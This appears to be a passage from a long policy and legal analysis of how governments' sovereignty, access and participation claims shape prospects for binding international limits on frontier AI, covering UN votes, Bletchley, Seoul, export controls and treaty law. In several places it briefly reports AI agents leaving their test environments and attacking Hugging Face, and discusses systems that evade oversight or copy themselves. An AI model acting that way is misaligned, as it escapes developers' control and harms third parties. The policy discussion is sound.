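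The Group also wanted member states to stay at the centre of the process, with full respect for their sovereignty, circumstances, development priorities and "policy space". The last term comes from trade talks. At a UN conference in São Paulo in 2004, governments used it to mean the freedom that international commitments leave for domestic policy, and agreed that each government should weigh the benefits of accepting a rule against the loss of that freedom. A state that asks for policy space may therefore still accept binding rules, but it wants to keep enough freedom to develop.

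The statements contain more about safety than their emphasis on development suggests. On 8 May the Group of 77 declared that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks" and that adequate safeguards were necessary. This was a stronger position than that of the New Delhi Declaration, which many of the same governments had endorsed in February and which was almost entirely voluntary. The Group named discrimination, bias and exclusion as the harms, and did not use "systemic risks" in the EU's sense.

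Five days later, at a session on safe and trustworthy AI, the Group of 77 asked for meaningful human oversight, especially where AI affects people's rights, and for stronger accountability of technology companies under national and international law. It also said there was "no one-size-fits-all model" for governing AI, and that common approaches should not impose standards many countries lack the capacity to implement.

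This last objection is stronger against some rules than others. Most members could not comply with a rule that required every state to run its own laboratory for testing frontier models, but a rule that applied only to states where companies train such models would affect hardly any member except China. The Group did not distinguish between the two, perhaps because the organisers of the session had not put frontier limits up for discussion.

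In the same speech, the Group argued that talks on oversight are meaningful only if they come with technology transfer on preferential terms, better financing and training. Poorer countries could use this argument to bargain, accepting strict rules in return for help, or to postpone rules until the help arrives. Developing countries accepted rules in return for help under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Its parties set up a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, and every UN member has since joined the protocol.

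None of the three statements mentions frontier models, loss of control or AI-designed weapons, and none supports or opposes slowing AI down. The Group delivered all of them before it became public later in July that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, so they are poor evidence of what members thought by the autumn. The Group came closest to objecting to a future limit in its speech of 8 May, when it warned that measures restricting technology flows could widen the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". Its members were probably thinking of export controls.

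### Russia's resolution

In November, Russia, which does not belong to the Group of 77, put much of the Group's language to a vote. Its draft resolution supports the work of the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, and covers only non-military AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ*. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions.

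Russia's draft UN resolution on AI affirms the UN's central role in the global discussion of AI and stresses technology transfer, linguistic diversity, digital sovereignty and closing the digital divide, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes the "monopolization" of AI by a small group of countries and companies. The draft also has a clause on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. These are claims to access and control, and none of the reported provisions would limit what a developer may build.

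Several governments that support the UN's AI bodies voted against the draft anyway. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Ireland presumably meant the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies, probably a reference to open-source AI.

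Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told the committee that his delegation had already removed the most contentious passages. Other delegations had accused it of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the summary of the Geneva Dialogue and paying too much attention to open-source technology. After the vote, he accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions on technology sharing and aid. The EU's complaint seems more than a pretext, since governments will use the review to decide whether the Panel and Dialogue need new terms. But rich countries gain from delays in technology transfer, so Chumakov may have been partly right about motives.

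Supporters and abstainers also had mixed reasons. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in creating AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reports that Qatar voted yes. The vote came one day after Washington announced its chip deal, so Qatar evidently saw no conflict between buying from the United States and voting against technological monopoly.

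Russian officials have claimed that most countries are behind them. The draft won 58% of the votes for and against, which is how the Assembly counts a majority, but only 41% of the UN's 193 members voted for it. Even if every yes vote came from the Group of 77, more than 50 of its members did not support a text written largely in the group's own vocabulary. China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity addressed similar issues and passed without a vote. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions on the draft instead of 42, but it may have confused the draft with a trade resolution for which it also reports 47. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and it usually confirms what its committees approve.

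Russia supports some UN forums more than others. The day after the Security Council meeting in September, its mission warned that Western countries, which it said dominate the Council, would try to impose a self-interested approach to AI at the expense of more inclusive forums, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Russia can veto any binding Council decision, so the Council could not impose an approach on it. The mission was perhaps more concerned about who sets the agenda, or about smaller countries that have no veto.

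Russia has also resisted limits on military AI. According to the United Nations, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution in 2025 on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9. Russia voted against it, as did France, Argentina, North Korea and five others. Russia's ambassador has said he sees no reason for additional restrictions on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

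Russia had already shown its preference for national control in 2024, when it co-sponsored the failed amendment on domestic jurisdiction to the Pact for the Future. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Vladimir Putin offered other countries cooperation on AI that would preserve national sovereignty and protect data, according to Life.ru's *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026). Western sanctions have kept Russia from legally buying advanced chips since 2022, so it has an obvious reason to support access to technology. Its position is therefore close to Washington's in opposing outside limits and to the Group of 77's in seeking that access.

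### Would a pause freeze inequality?

Dar's warning reflects a broader argument that a pause applied equally to everyone would have unequal effects, because it would stop the race while a few countries are far ahead. Whether that is true depends on what the pause covers.

Suppose the leading company trains its best model with 100 times as much computing power as a laboratory in Lagos, and both double their computing power every year. With no rule, the ratio is still 100 to 1 after seven years. If a treaty capped everyone at the leader's present level, the Lagos laboratory would reach that level in a little under seven years. A two-year pause by the leader alone would cut the ratio to 25 to 1. Of the three rules considered here, only one that forbade each developer to exceed its own previous run would freeze the ratio for as long as it lasted.

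So a ceiling on the frontier should narrow the gap, provided that the laboratory in Lagos can keep doubling. That could be hard, because it needs chips that Washington may refuse to license, and investors might lose interest in AI during a pause. The leading companies would also keep their customers, data centres and revenue from models they had already trained, while the ceiling on training would bar new rivals from overtaking them.

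Developing countries also stand to gain a lot from AI, and a pause might delay those gains. The Straits Times cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right circumstances. If the gain built up evenly and a two-year pause delayed all of it, the region's economy would be about 0.8% smaller after ten years than without the pause. This is close to a worst case, because most of the gain does not depend on frontier AI. The World Bank believes AI could give poor countries a century's worth of development in a decade, but says this depends on electricity, connectivity and skills. A clinic without reliable electricity cannot use today's models and would not benefit from better ones next year.

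The reply to the freezing argument is that the countries with the least AI are also the most exposed to its failures. Briceño of Belize came close to saying this at the Assembly when he warned that badly governed AI could "expose critical systems". A Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November that the median time between the discovery of a software weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, EconoTimes reports. A large bank can have engineers on call to repair its systems within a day, but a small country's customs service often cannot. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals without frontier AI crippled its finance ministry's computers.

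If somebody used AI to design a new pathogen as a weapon, as Amodei fears, poor countries would probably wait longest for protection, as they did in the Covid-19 pandemic. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose, while most people in rich countries had received at least one.

The exposure argument has weaknesses too. A cyberattack can disrupt less in countries whose economies rely less on computers. Exposure is also a reason to want stronger AI for defence, since a pause would not take away the capable models that attackers can already download. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model to defend itself in July. The shortage of doctors and teachers is also certain, while nobody can say how likely the worst outcomes are.

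On balance, the exposure argument makes a good case for a limit that applies only at the frontier, because such a limit would take little away from poor countries and might spare them a disaster they could not handle. It is a much weaker defence of measures that restrict what these countries can use today. President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to address both concerns at the Assembly. According to Global Times, he said every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and should be able to audit the systems it uses instead of relying on a few private companies.

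Guterres told the Assembly that the climate crisis and AI were chapters of the same story, about who has power and who does not. The comparison suggests that developing countries might eventually split over AI, as they did over climate. In the negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement, small island states pushed for a stricter limit on warming because rising seas threatened them first, and they got the 1.5°C goal into the text, while India resisted binding caps on its own emissions. But islanders could see the sea rising, and the dangers of frontier AI are harder to show to voters. Mottley and Briceño lead the kind of small, exposed countries that might make a similar case about AI, but in their reported remarks they asked for a part in writing the rules and did not propose a limit.

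## How the claims compare, and what the same governments have signed

Nearly every government wants a part in writing the rules on AI, as Mottley and Briceño do, but most also want something else. The table compares what six governments or groups claimed between 2023 and 2026, where they argued for it and how they responded to the idea of binding limits. The Gulf row mainly describes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Group of 77 row describes common statements, from which individual members often depart.

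| Government or group | Non-interference claim | Access claim | Control claim | Participation claim | Main forums | Position on binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Does not make it against international bodies | Opposes "exclusive groups" and coercive trade measures | Sellers must obey local law, and states choose their own suppliers | Wants equal rules made by consensus | UN bodies, the Shanghai AI conference, WAICO | Supports talks on a UN institution and wants human control of AI, but proposes no cap |
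| United States | Makes it openly, at the Security Council and the General Assembly | Makes none, and offers partners access under licence | Accepts it for every state, but objects to foreign rules on American companies | Makes none, and voted against the UN panel's members | UN bodies, the AI summits, Pax Silica | Rejects limits run by international bodies |
| India | Has not made it, though "primacy of Member States" could support it | Opposes "technology denial" | Each nation builds models for its own goals | Wants the Global South to have a stake in the rules | UN bodies, the New Delhi summit, BRICS, Pax Silica | Proposed testing protocols in 2023, took no position on frontier limits in autumn 2026 |
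| Gulf states | Absent from their main policy texts | Pursue it through deals with Washington | Want local data and local tools; Saudi Arabia would also host data under foreign law | Want a seat at the table | Bilateral deals, ICESCO, UN meetings in Geneva | The UAE supports rules against tools "intended to harm" |
| Group of 77 | Asks for respect for sovereignty, within UN cooperation | Its main claim | Wants "policy space" and no single model of governance | Wants a fair part in shaping the rules | The UN's Global Dialogue and its preparatory meetings | Calls voluntary approaches insufficient, takes no position on frontier AI |
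| Russia | Came close in 2024, with its amendment on domestic jurisdiction | Opposes "monopolization" | Supports digital sovereignty | Prefers the General Assembly to the Security Council | UN bodies, BRICS | Sees no need for more limits on military AI, and its 2026 resolution sets none on civilian AI |

### Freedom from rules and entry to the technology

Of the six governments, only the United States makes freedom from international rules its main demand. The others mostly want access to the technology, or better terms for the access they have. An obvious explanation is that the United States needs little from other countries because it has a large lead in computing power.

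A country's strength in AI only partly explains its position. The Biden administration also governed the leading AI power but was willing to work on AI through the UN. Argentina has no frontier laboratory, yet Milei sounds more like Trump than most leaders of richer countries do. China is second in computing power and still complains about access. A strong position lets a government refuse rules with little immediate harm to itself, but whether it does so depends a good deal on who is in office.

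The demands for freedom and for access also have different legal structures. In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers used the word "right" for several relations. If one party has a claim, another has a duty to satisfy it, whereas an immunity means only that others lack the power to change the holder's legal position. Trump asserts an immunity, and other states can respect it by making no rules for the United States. India's objection to technology denial implies that somebody has a duty to sell, or at least not to refuse without good reason.

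The claims conflict because an international body could enforce a duty to sell chips to India only by overruling the US Commerce Department. Trump would correctly call that foreign control of American AI policy.

China filed a complaint against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. The United States replied that the controls concerned national security and that WTO dispute settlement could not review or resolve them. WTO law has an exception for essential security interests, but members disagree about how far a judge may examine its use. The complaint has not led to a ruling, and China would have struggled to enforce one because the United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019.

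Export controls already limit AI development in countries that cannot make advanced chips. Biden's diffusion rule would have allowed countries such as India and Saudi Arabia the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips each. If every chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that stock could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days, or about six such runs a year. The United States wrote this rough cap on the pace of AI development for more than 100 other countries without negotiating it.

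American officials can reply that refusing to sell is not the same as governing, since the buyer is free to look elsewhere. That argument has legal merit, but buyers have few alternatives. Washington also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, including the best chips from Taiwan. The operator of a Saudi data centre who wants to rent to a large Chinese customer now has to consider American licensing as well as Saudi law. The exporter's claim to control its technology conflicts here with the host's claim to control its territory.

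Rich allies have a milder version of the same problem. In June 2026, days after the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The Pax Silica coalition also depends on trust. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some critics call it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but argues that the coalition was always more about AI than chips.

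Membership does not determine who gets chips, however. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* points out that Washington announced it would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in the same week as the coalition's founding summit. China is not a member of the coalition and is the main target of the controls.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Most of the governments in the table have signed texts that are more favorable to limits on AI than their recent speeches. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Silicon Republic's *Bletchley Declaration* (2023) lists the United States, China, Britain and India among the signatories. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Nigeria also signed, but Russia did not. According to the Institute of Export and International Trade, the signatories agreed that AI has the "potential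 for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) places the main responsibility on companies. Those developing unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and other measures. Governments "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. They also accept that national approaches may differ with circumstances and legal frameworks, which leaves room for nearly everything that sovereignty claims later defended.

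A text's title does not decide whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain, were a binding agreement because they recorded real commitments. The Bletchley Declaration is political rather than legally binding because its signatories resolved to cooperate and encouraged others to act, but did not commit to any definite step that a court could order them to take.

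The Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024 came closer to setting a limit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* names 27 countries and the EU as signatories, including India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Nigeria and the United States. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list. Mexico and New Zealand are on it but had not signed at Bletchley.

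The ministers agreed that "severe risks could be posed" by frontier AI that meaningfully helps non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of systems that can evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission. Two years later, OpenAI's agents did some of these things when they left their test environments and attacked Hugging Face.

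The ministers also undertook to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the criteria they might use, including a model's capabilities and "propensities", its resistance to attack, and where and how widely people use it. Agreeing on a test for whether a model can write working attack code is hard, and agreeing on a test for its propensities is harder, because that test has to show what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

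Britain's technology secretary said at the time that governments would work together "to set thresholds where risks become severe", as The Independent reported. The signatories planned to discuss proposals at the next summit, in France. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no threshold, and the United States refused to sign it. The ministers in Seoul had also not agreed what a government should do when a model crossed a threshold, so even finished thresholds could not have stopped anyone without another agreement.

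The United States and Nigeria signed both texts and then changed their tone most sharply. Biden's officials signed for the United States. Tinubu's government signed for Nigeria three years before Shettima, speaking on Tinubu's behalf, rejected "paranoia". Neither government had to withdraw its signature, because signing had not legally bound it. The lists of signatories therefore show what governments thought in 2023 and 2024 and are a poor guide to what they would accept now.

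Some of the concern about severe risks survived the change of government in Washington. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed frameworks set by international bodies but saw "potential benefits" in collaborating with partners on some issues, including real-world harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The National reports that Helberg said the same month that the administration viewed danger "in a practical way", in terms of threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security. That view could cover an AI-assisted attack on a power station, but it sounds narrower than the Seoul statement's concern with systems that evade human control.

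### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a more specific principle when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and wanted both countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

Biden and Xi signed no joint document, but a leader's words can still bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that public statements by France's president and ministers had bound the country to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the statements showed an intention to be bound. The Lima wording is weaker. The leaders affirmed a need but did not promise to meet it, so a court would probably treat the statement as a shared policy rather than a binding commitment.

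The Lima statement is also narrow. It would allow a president to decide whether to launch when the only evidence that missiles would land in eight minutes was an AI system's analysis of radar signals. It gives neither country a way to inspect the other's command systems.

Other nuclear powers have said similar things. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told Non-Proliferation Treaty members that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to using nuclear weapons. The annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 states that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Russia has been less willing to say such things, and it voted against the General Assembly's 2025 text on AI in nuclear command systems. But France also voted against the text, which shows that a government can accept human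 control as its own policy and still refuse to discuss it on terms that other states have drafted.

Washington and Beijing could agree in Lima without giving up anything they wanted. Their later arguments over global governance do not contradict the agreement, because most of them concern civilian AI. Governments negotiate military AI and the security risks of civilian AI separately, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI also treats them separately in its yearbook chapter on 2024.

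### The BRICS statement of 2025

BRICS, a group of emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the UAE by the time its leaders met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Their statement on AI combines three of the four claims. *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*, in The Guardian (Nigeria), quotes the leaders' support for "the right of all countries" to benefit from the digital economy and develop capacity in AI research. Fourteen months later, Jaishankar told the General Assembly that each nation could build its own models.

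The leaders said each country must keep the right to shape AI policy according to its own development goals and laws. They also wanted all countries to have fair access to AI, with support for open-source models and open science. But they made these demands as part of a proposal for global governance, centered on the UN and developed through consensus. They thought uncoordinated rules would increase inequality and leave developing countries out.

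The Rio statement does not bind BRICS members. It covers only non-military AI, so it does not address further limits on military AI, which Russia has argued against. Its terms are broad enough for members to move in different directions afterwards. India joined Pax Silica seven months later, and China founded WAICO, whose members include Russia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Indonesia. In September 2026, South Africa and the UAE signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, which asks for much more outside scrutiny of companies than BRICS had.

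### The American and Chinese channel

When Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, Trump promised important discussions on AI, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The next day, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

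The two governments described the arrangement separately and made no treaty. An incident channel lets either government warn the other about a failure, and perhaps keep it from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It does not limit what companies in either country may train. Trump could accept it because no international body has a role in it.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement in September 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They agreed their first limits on missiles in May 1972. Negotiations on those limits had begun in 1969, so the notification agreement did not cause them, but it did not depend on them either. A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, Beijing refused a call from the American defence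 secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Chips also came up quickly in an earlier attempt at an AI dialogue. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and the Chinese side used the meeting to protest American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

The Trump and Xi governments planned another exchange by November 2026. On 19 November the Commerce Department issued its new rule on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Any talks held by then had not persuaded Washington to relax that part of its chip controls. A bilateral channel also leaves other countries' participation claim unanswered. Chinese officials could learn of an incident in an American laboratory before Australian or Barbadian officials do.

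### Governments on both the American and the Nordic lists

At least five governments, those of Bahrain, Estonia, Finland, Kazakhstan and the UAE, signed both the American Joint Statement on AI Opportunity in June 2026 and the Finnish–Norwegian Call for Control of Frontier AI Models three months later. The Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Suomi osallistuu tekoälyä ja luotettavia teknologiatoimitusketjuja käsittelevään Pax Silica-huippukokoukseen* (2026) records Finland's signature on the American text, and the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* records Kazakhstan's. Mussa's *Эстония присоединилась к возглавляемой США инициативе Pax Silica* (2026) confirms Estonia's, and Middle East AI News covers Bahrain's and the UAE's.

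Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Singapore probably belong on the list too, which would make ten. All five signed the Nordic call and are members of Pax Silica. According to Middle East AI News, every Pax Silica member signed the Joint Statement, but at the summit Helberg said only that "many of our governments" would sign, according to NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*.

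*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists all 22 launch signatories of the Nordic text. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, and this differs from a common count. India, Japan, Italy and Qatar signed the American statement but were not on the Nordic list at launch.

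A government can sign both the American and Nordic texts without contradicting itself, because the American one does not rule out safety tests and the Nordic one only asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Signing the American statement did not commit Estonia to Helberg's interpretation of it, which would be harder to reconcile with the Nordic text. Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reports that Helberg said in his speech that the future belongs to those who build first, not those who regulate first.

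Some governments had more senior officials sign the Nordic call than the American statement. A department head signed the American statement for Finland, an ambassador for Bahrain and a deputy prime minister for Kazakhstan. Finland's president and prime minister, Bahrain's foreign minister and Kazakhstan's president signed the Nordic call. This may only reflect how the organisers collected names, since Finland and Norway wanted leaders to sign and the American summit was a working meeting. It is at least weak evidence that these governments are not embarrassed by the call.

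Kazakhstan has signed on to the most varied set of statements and groups. It endorsed the Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), then joined Pax Silica and signed the Joint Statement in June, helped found China's WAICO in July and signed the Nordic call in September. Kazakhstan is a middle-sized country that trades with every camp, so it has good reason to sign anything that does it no harm.

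A missing signature can also mislead about a government's position. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the Nordic call. Washington's absence is consistent with its other statements, but France's is at odds with what its foreign minister told the Security Council two days later.

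### Could the claims become customary law?

None of these texts is a binding treaty, but states can also create law by what they do. The Statute of the International Court of Justice defines international custom as evidence of "a general practice accepted as law". For a custom to exist, states must behave in much the same way, and they must do so because they believe the law requires or permits it, not out of convenience or politeness.

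Claims that governments repeat have become law before. On 28 September 1945, President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf, the seabed next to the coast, for the United States. Other coastal states made similar claims, governments wrote the idea into a convention in 1958, and in 1969 the International Court of Justice treated its core as customary law. Truman's claim spread partly because other coastal states could copy it without taking anything from the United States.

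An access claim lacks that advantage because it requires a seller to give something up. State practice also weighs against it, since the main suppliers, including China, all restrict some exports. In the 1969 continental shelf cases, the Court said that practice had to be extensive and virtually uniform, and include the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For chips, those are the supplier countries, which act as if they have the right to refuse sales.

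General Assembly votes could be evidence of what states believe the law to be, but the size of the majority matters. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court found that a series of Assembly resolutions calling their use illegal fell short of showing a shared legal belief, because many states had voted against them or abstained. Russia's AI resolution is weaker evidence still, because fewer than half the UN's members voted for it. China's 2024 resolution on capacity building passed without a vote, but in it the Assembly encourages assistance and does not describe a legal duty to sell.

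The control claim needs no new customary law, because a state's authority over its own territory is one of the oldest rules of international law. AI adds difficult cases, such as a model in one country that serves users in another. Governments have started to disagree about these cases and have not settled them through practice.

Even if non-interference in AI development became customary law, it would change less than its supporters might hope. States may already develop AI unless a rule forbids it, and ordinary custom does not stop them from agreeing on a different rule by treaty. If Norway, Kenya and Singapore bound themselves to a limit, the United States would have no legal objection, however often it had spoken against global governance. Non-interference could block such a treaty only as a peremptory norm, one of the few rules, like the ban on genocide, that no treaty may override.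 Nobody has seriously proposed giving it that status.

Time is a lesser obstacle, because custom can form quickly when other states do not object. After the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957, none of the many countries it passed over protested that it had violated their airspace, and free passage in orbit soon became accepted law. In the AI debate, however, governments protest against each other's positions almost every time the UN meets. They also describe their own commitments as voluntary, which is good evidence that they do not consider themselves legally bound.

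Human control over nuclear launches is the best candidate for a new rule of customary international law. Four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have publicly supported it, and few, if any, governments openly defend the opposite. A lawyer arguing for the rule would still have to show that these governments regard human control as a legal duty as well as sensible policy. Secrecy makes that harder, because outsiders cannot see how the command systems work and governments have strong reasons not to reveal this.

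A state that clearly and consistently opposes a new customary rule while it is forming can claim an exemption as a persistent objector. If testing of frontier models ever became a customary duty, Washington could cite Kratsios's speeches and the vote against the Panel's members. Lawyers opposing that claim would point to Bletchley and Seoul, where the United States accepted that developers had a responsibility to test and that governments should work on thresholds.

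## What the claims leave open for a global risk limit

Customary international law is unlikely to produce a limit on frontier AI soon, so governments that want one will have to write a treaty. Officials who oppose a treaty often imply that signing one would reduce a state's sovereignty. An international court rejected that argument in 1923 in the Kiel Canal case, and the court's reasoning applies fairly well to AI.

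### Consent as an exercise of sovereignty

On 21 March 1921, German officials barred the British steamship *Wimbledon* from the Kiel Canal. It was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig, and Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. But Germany had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. When Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued, Germany replied that a neutral's rights were an essential part of its sovereignty and that it could not have given them up in advance.

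In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) repeats the principle and adds that states under another state's protection usually could not make their own treaties. In law, then, a government that can bind itself by treaty is more sovereign than one that cannot.

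Under a cap on training runs, the United States would keep its laboratories and data centres but accept a limit on how it used them, much as Germany kept the canal but had to run it in a certain way. American governments have accepted more intrusive terms for more sensitive sites. The New START treaty of 2010 let Russian inspectors visit American nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. The right of nations to remain sovereign, which Trump invoked, does not stop the United States from signing a treaty, though it is a reason to read one carefully.

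The case is less reassuring about how freely states consent, because Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion. A poor country that had to join an AI treaty before it could buy chips would have more choice than Germany had, but its government could still fairly complain of pressure.

The judges also said that, in case of doubt, a court should read a limit on sovereignty narrowly. The German judge, Schücking (1923), dissented because he wanted to go further and limit the state's sovereignty "as little as possible". In 2009 the International Court of Justice declined to presume that such clauses have a narrow meaning. Drafters would still be wise to write plainly, because "no training run above 10^27 operations" leaves much less to argue about than "no unreasonably dangerous systems".

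*Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, an article on the judgment, says the Court sidestepped the tension between international rules and state freedom. That seems right, since the judges showed that a state may accept a limit and remain sovereign, but gave no answer for when a state refuses one.

### A holdout with frontier capacity

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. If every other country agreed to cap its training runs and one country with frontier laboratories stayed out, that country's systems could still cause a global catastrophe. The others would also have reason to leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that states may be unwilling to hold back if doing so alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

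A holdout can also grow by attracting companies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about government AI safety institutes, describes the risk of "regulatory havens", where developers move to escape stricter rules. A country with cheap power and weak rules could become a frontier state this way without training its own researchers, if it could get the chips.

At present, only the United States or China could defeat a global risk limit by refusing it, because together they have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Most other countries could refuse a limit for some years without endangering anyone, though more countries' consent would matter if training became cheaper.

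The Security Council can sometimes bind states without their signatures, because UN members agree in the Charter to carry out its decisions. In resolution 1540 (2004), it ordered all states to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. The Council could issue a similar order on AI to Argentina or Kazakhstan, but the United States and China, the two states that matter most, could veto any order that applied to them.

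States can also withdraw their consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Under an AI treaty with a similar clause, a government could lawfully fill its data centres with chips, give notice, and start a training run the treaty had prohibited on the day its obligations ended. Longer notice periods would help, as would limits on chips as well as training runs.

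### Four forms of limit and the four claims

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Amodei proposed to the Security Council, conflicts with the fewest sovereignty claims. Governments could still build models, choose suppliers and write their own laws. The ban would restrict access only if exporters used it as an excuse to withhold ordinary biology software. The United States might object to a new secretariat, but governments could avoid creating one by attaching the ban to the Biological Weapons Convention, which Trump has offered to help enforce and nearly every state has joined.

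The Convention already forbids such weapons however they are made, so a pathogen designed with AI is illegal now. A new agreement would be useful mainly if it required developers to take steps such as testing whether their models help people make pathogens and blocking requests for that help. It would still not address systems that escape their developers' control.

A capability threshold addresses that danger but is hard to reconcile with the control claim, because somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed it. Washington would object to foreign testers in American laboratories. If each government tested only its own companies, the others would have to trust the results. Xinhua reports that Amodei asked for common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse. As a compromise, states could agree on the tests and run them at home. The ministers in Seoul had taken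 first steps toward this approach in 2024.

The participation claim is hard to satisfy for a global risk limit. If experts published a test of whether a model can help build a pathogen, terrorists could learn what to look for and companies could train their models to pass, but if the experts kept it secret, most countries would live under a rule whose content they could not see. States could instead negotiate which types of ability and what level of danger count, and leave the exact questions to a small group of testers from several regions. To protect access, the treaty could require developers to apply the same test to domestic and foreign customers, which would rule out orders that bar only foreigners from a model.

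A uniform cap on computing fits China's language of equal rights and would leave India room to build for years. The American non-interference claim is the main obstacle, since the cap would bind American companies first. Washington would probably be most open to an agreement with Beijing that the two governments verified themselves, rather than the UN. Such a deal would fail Mottley's test that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules, unless the two governments invited amendments before making it global. A cap that exempted models already in use, or gave each country a quota, would revive the complaint about nuclear haves and have-nots. A pace limit based on the size of each developer's own last training run would do the same, and is close to what Dar meant by gatekeeping.

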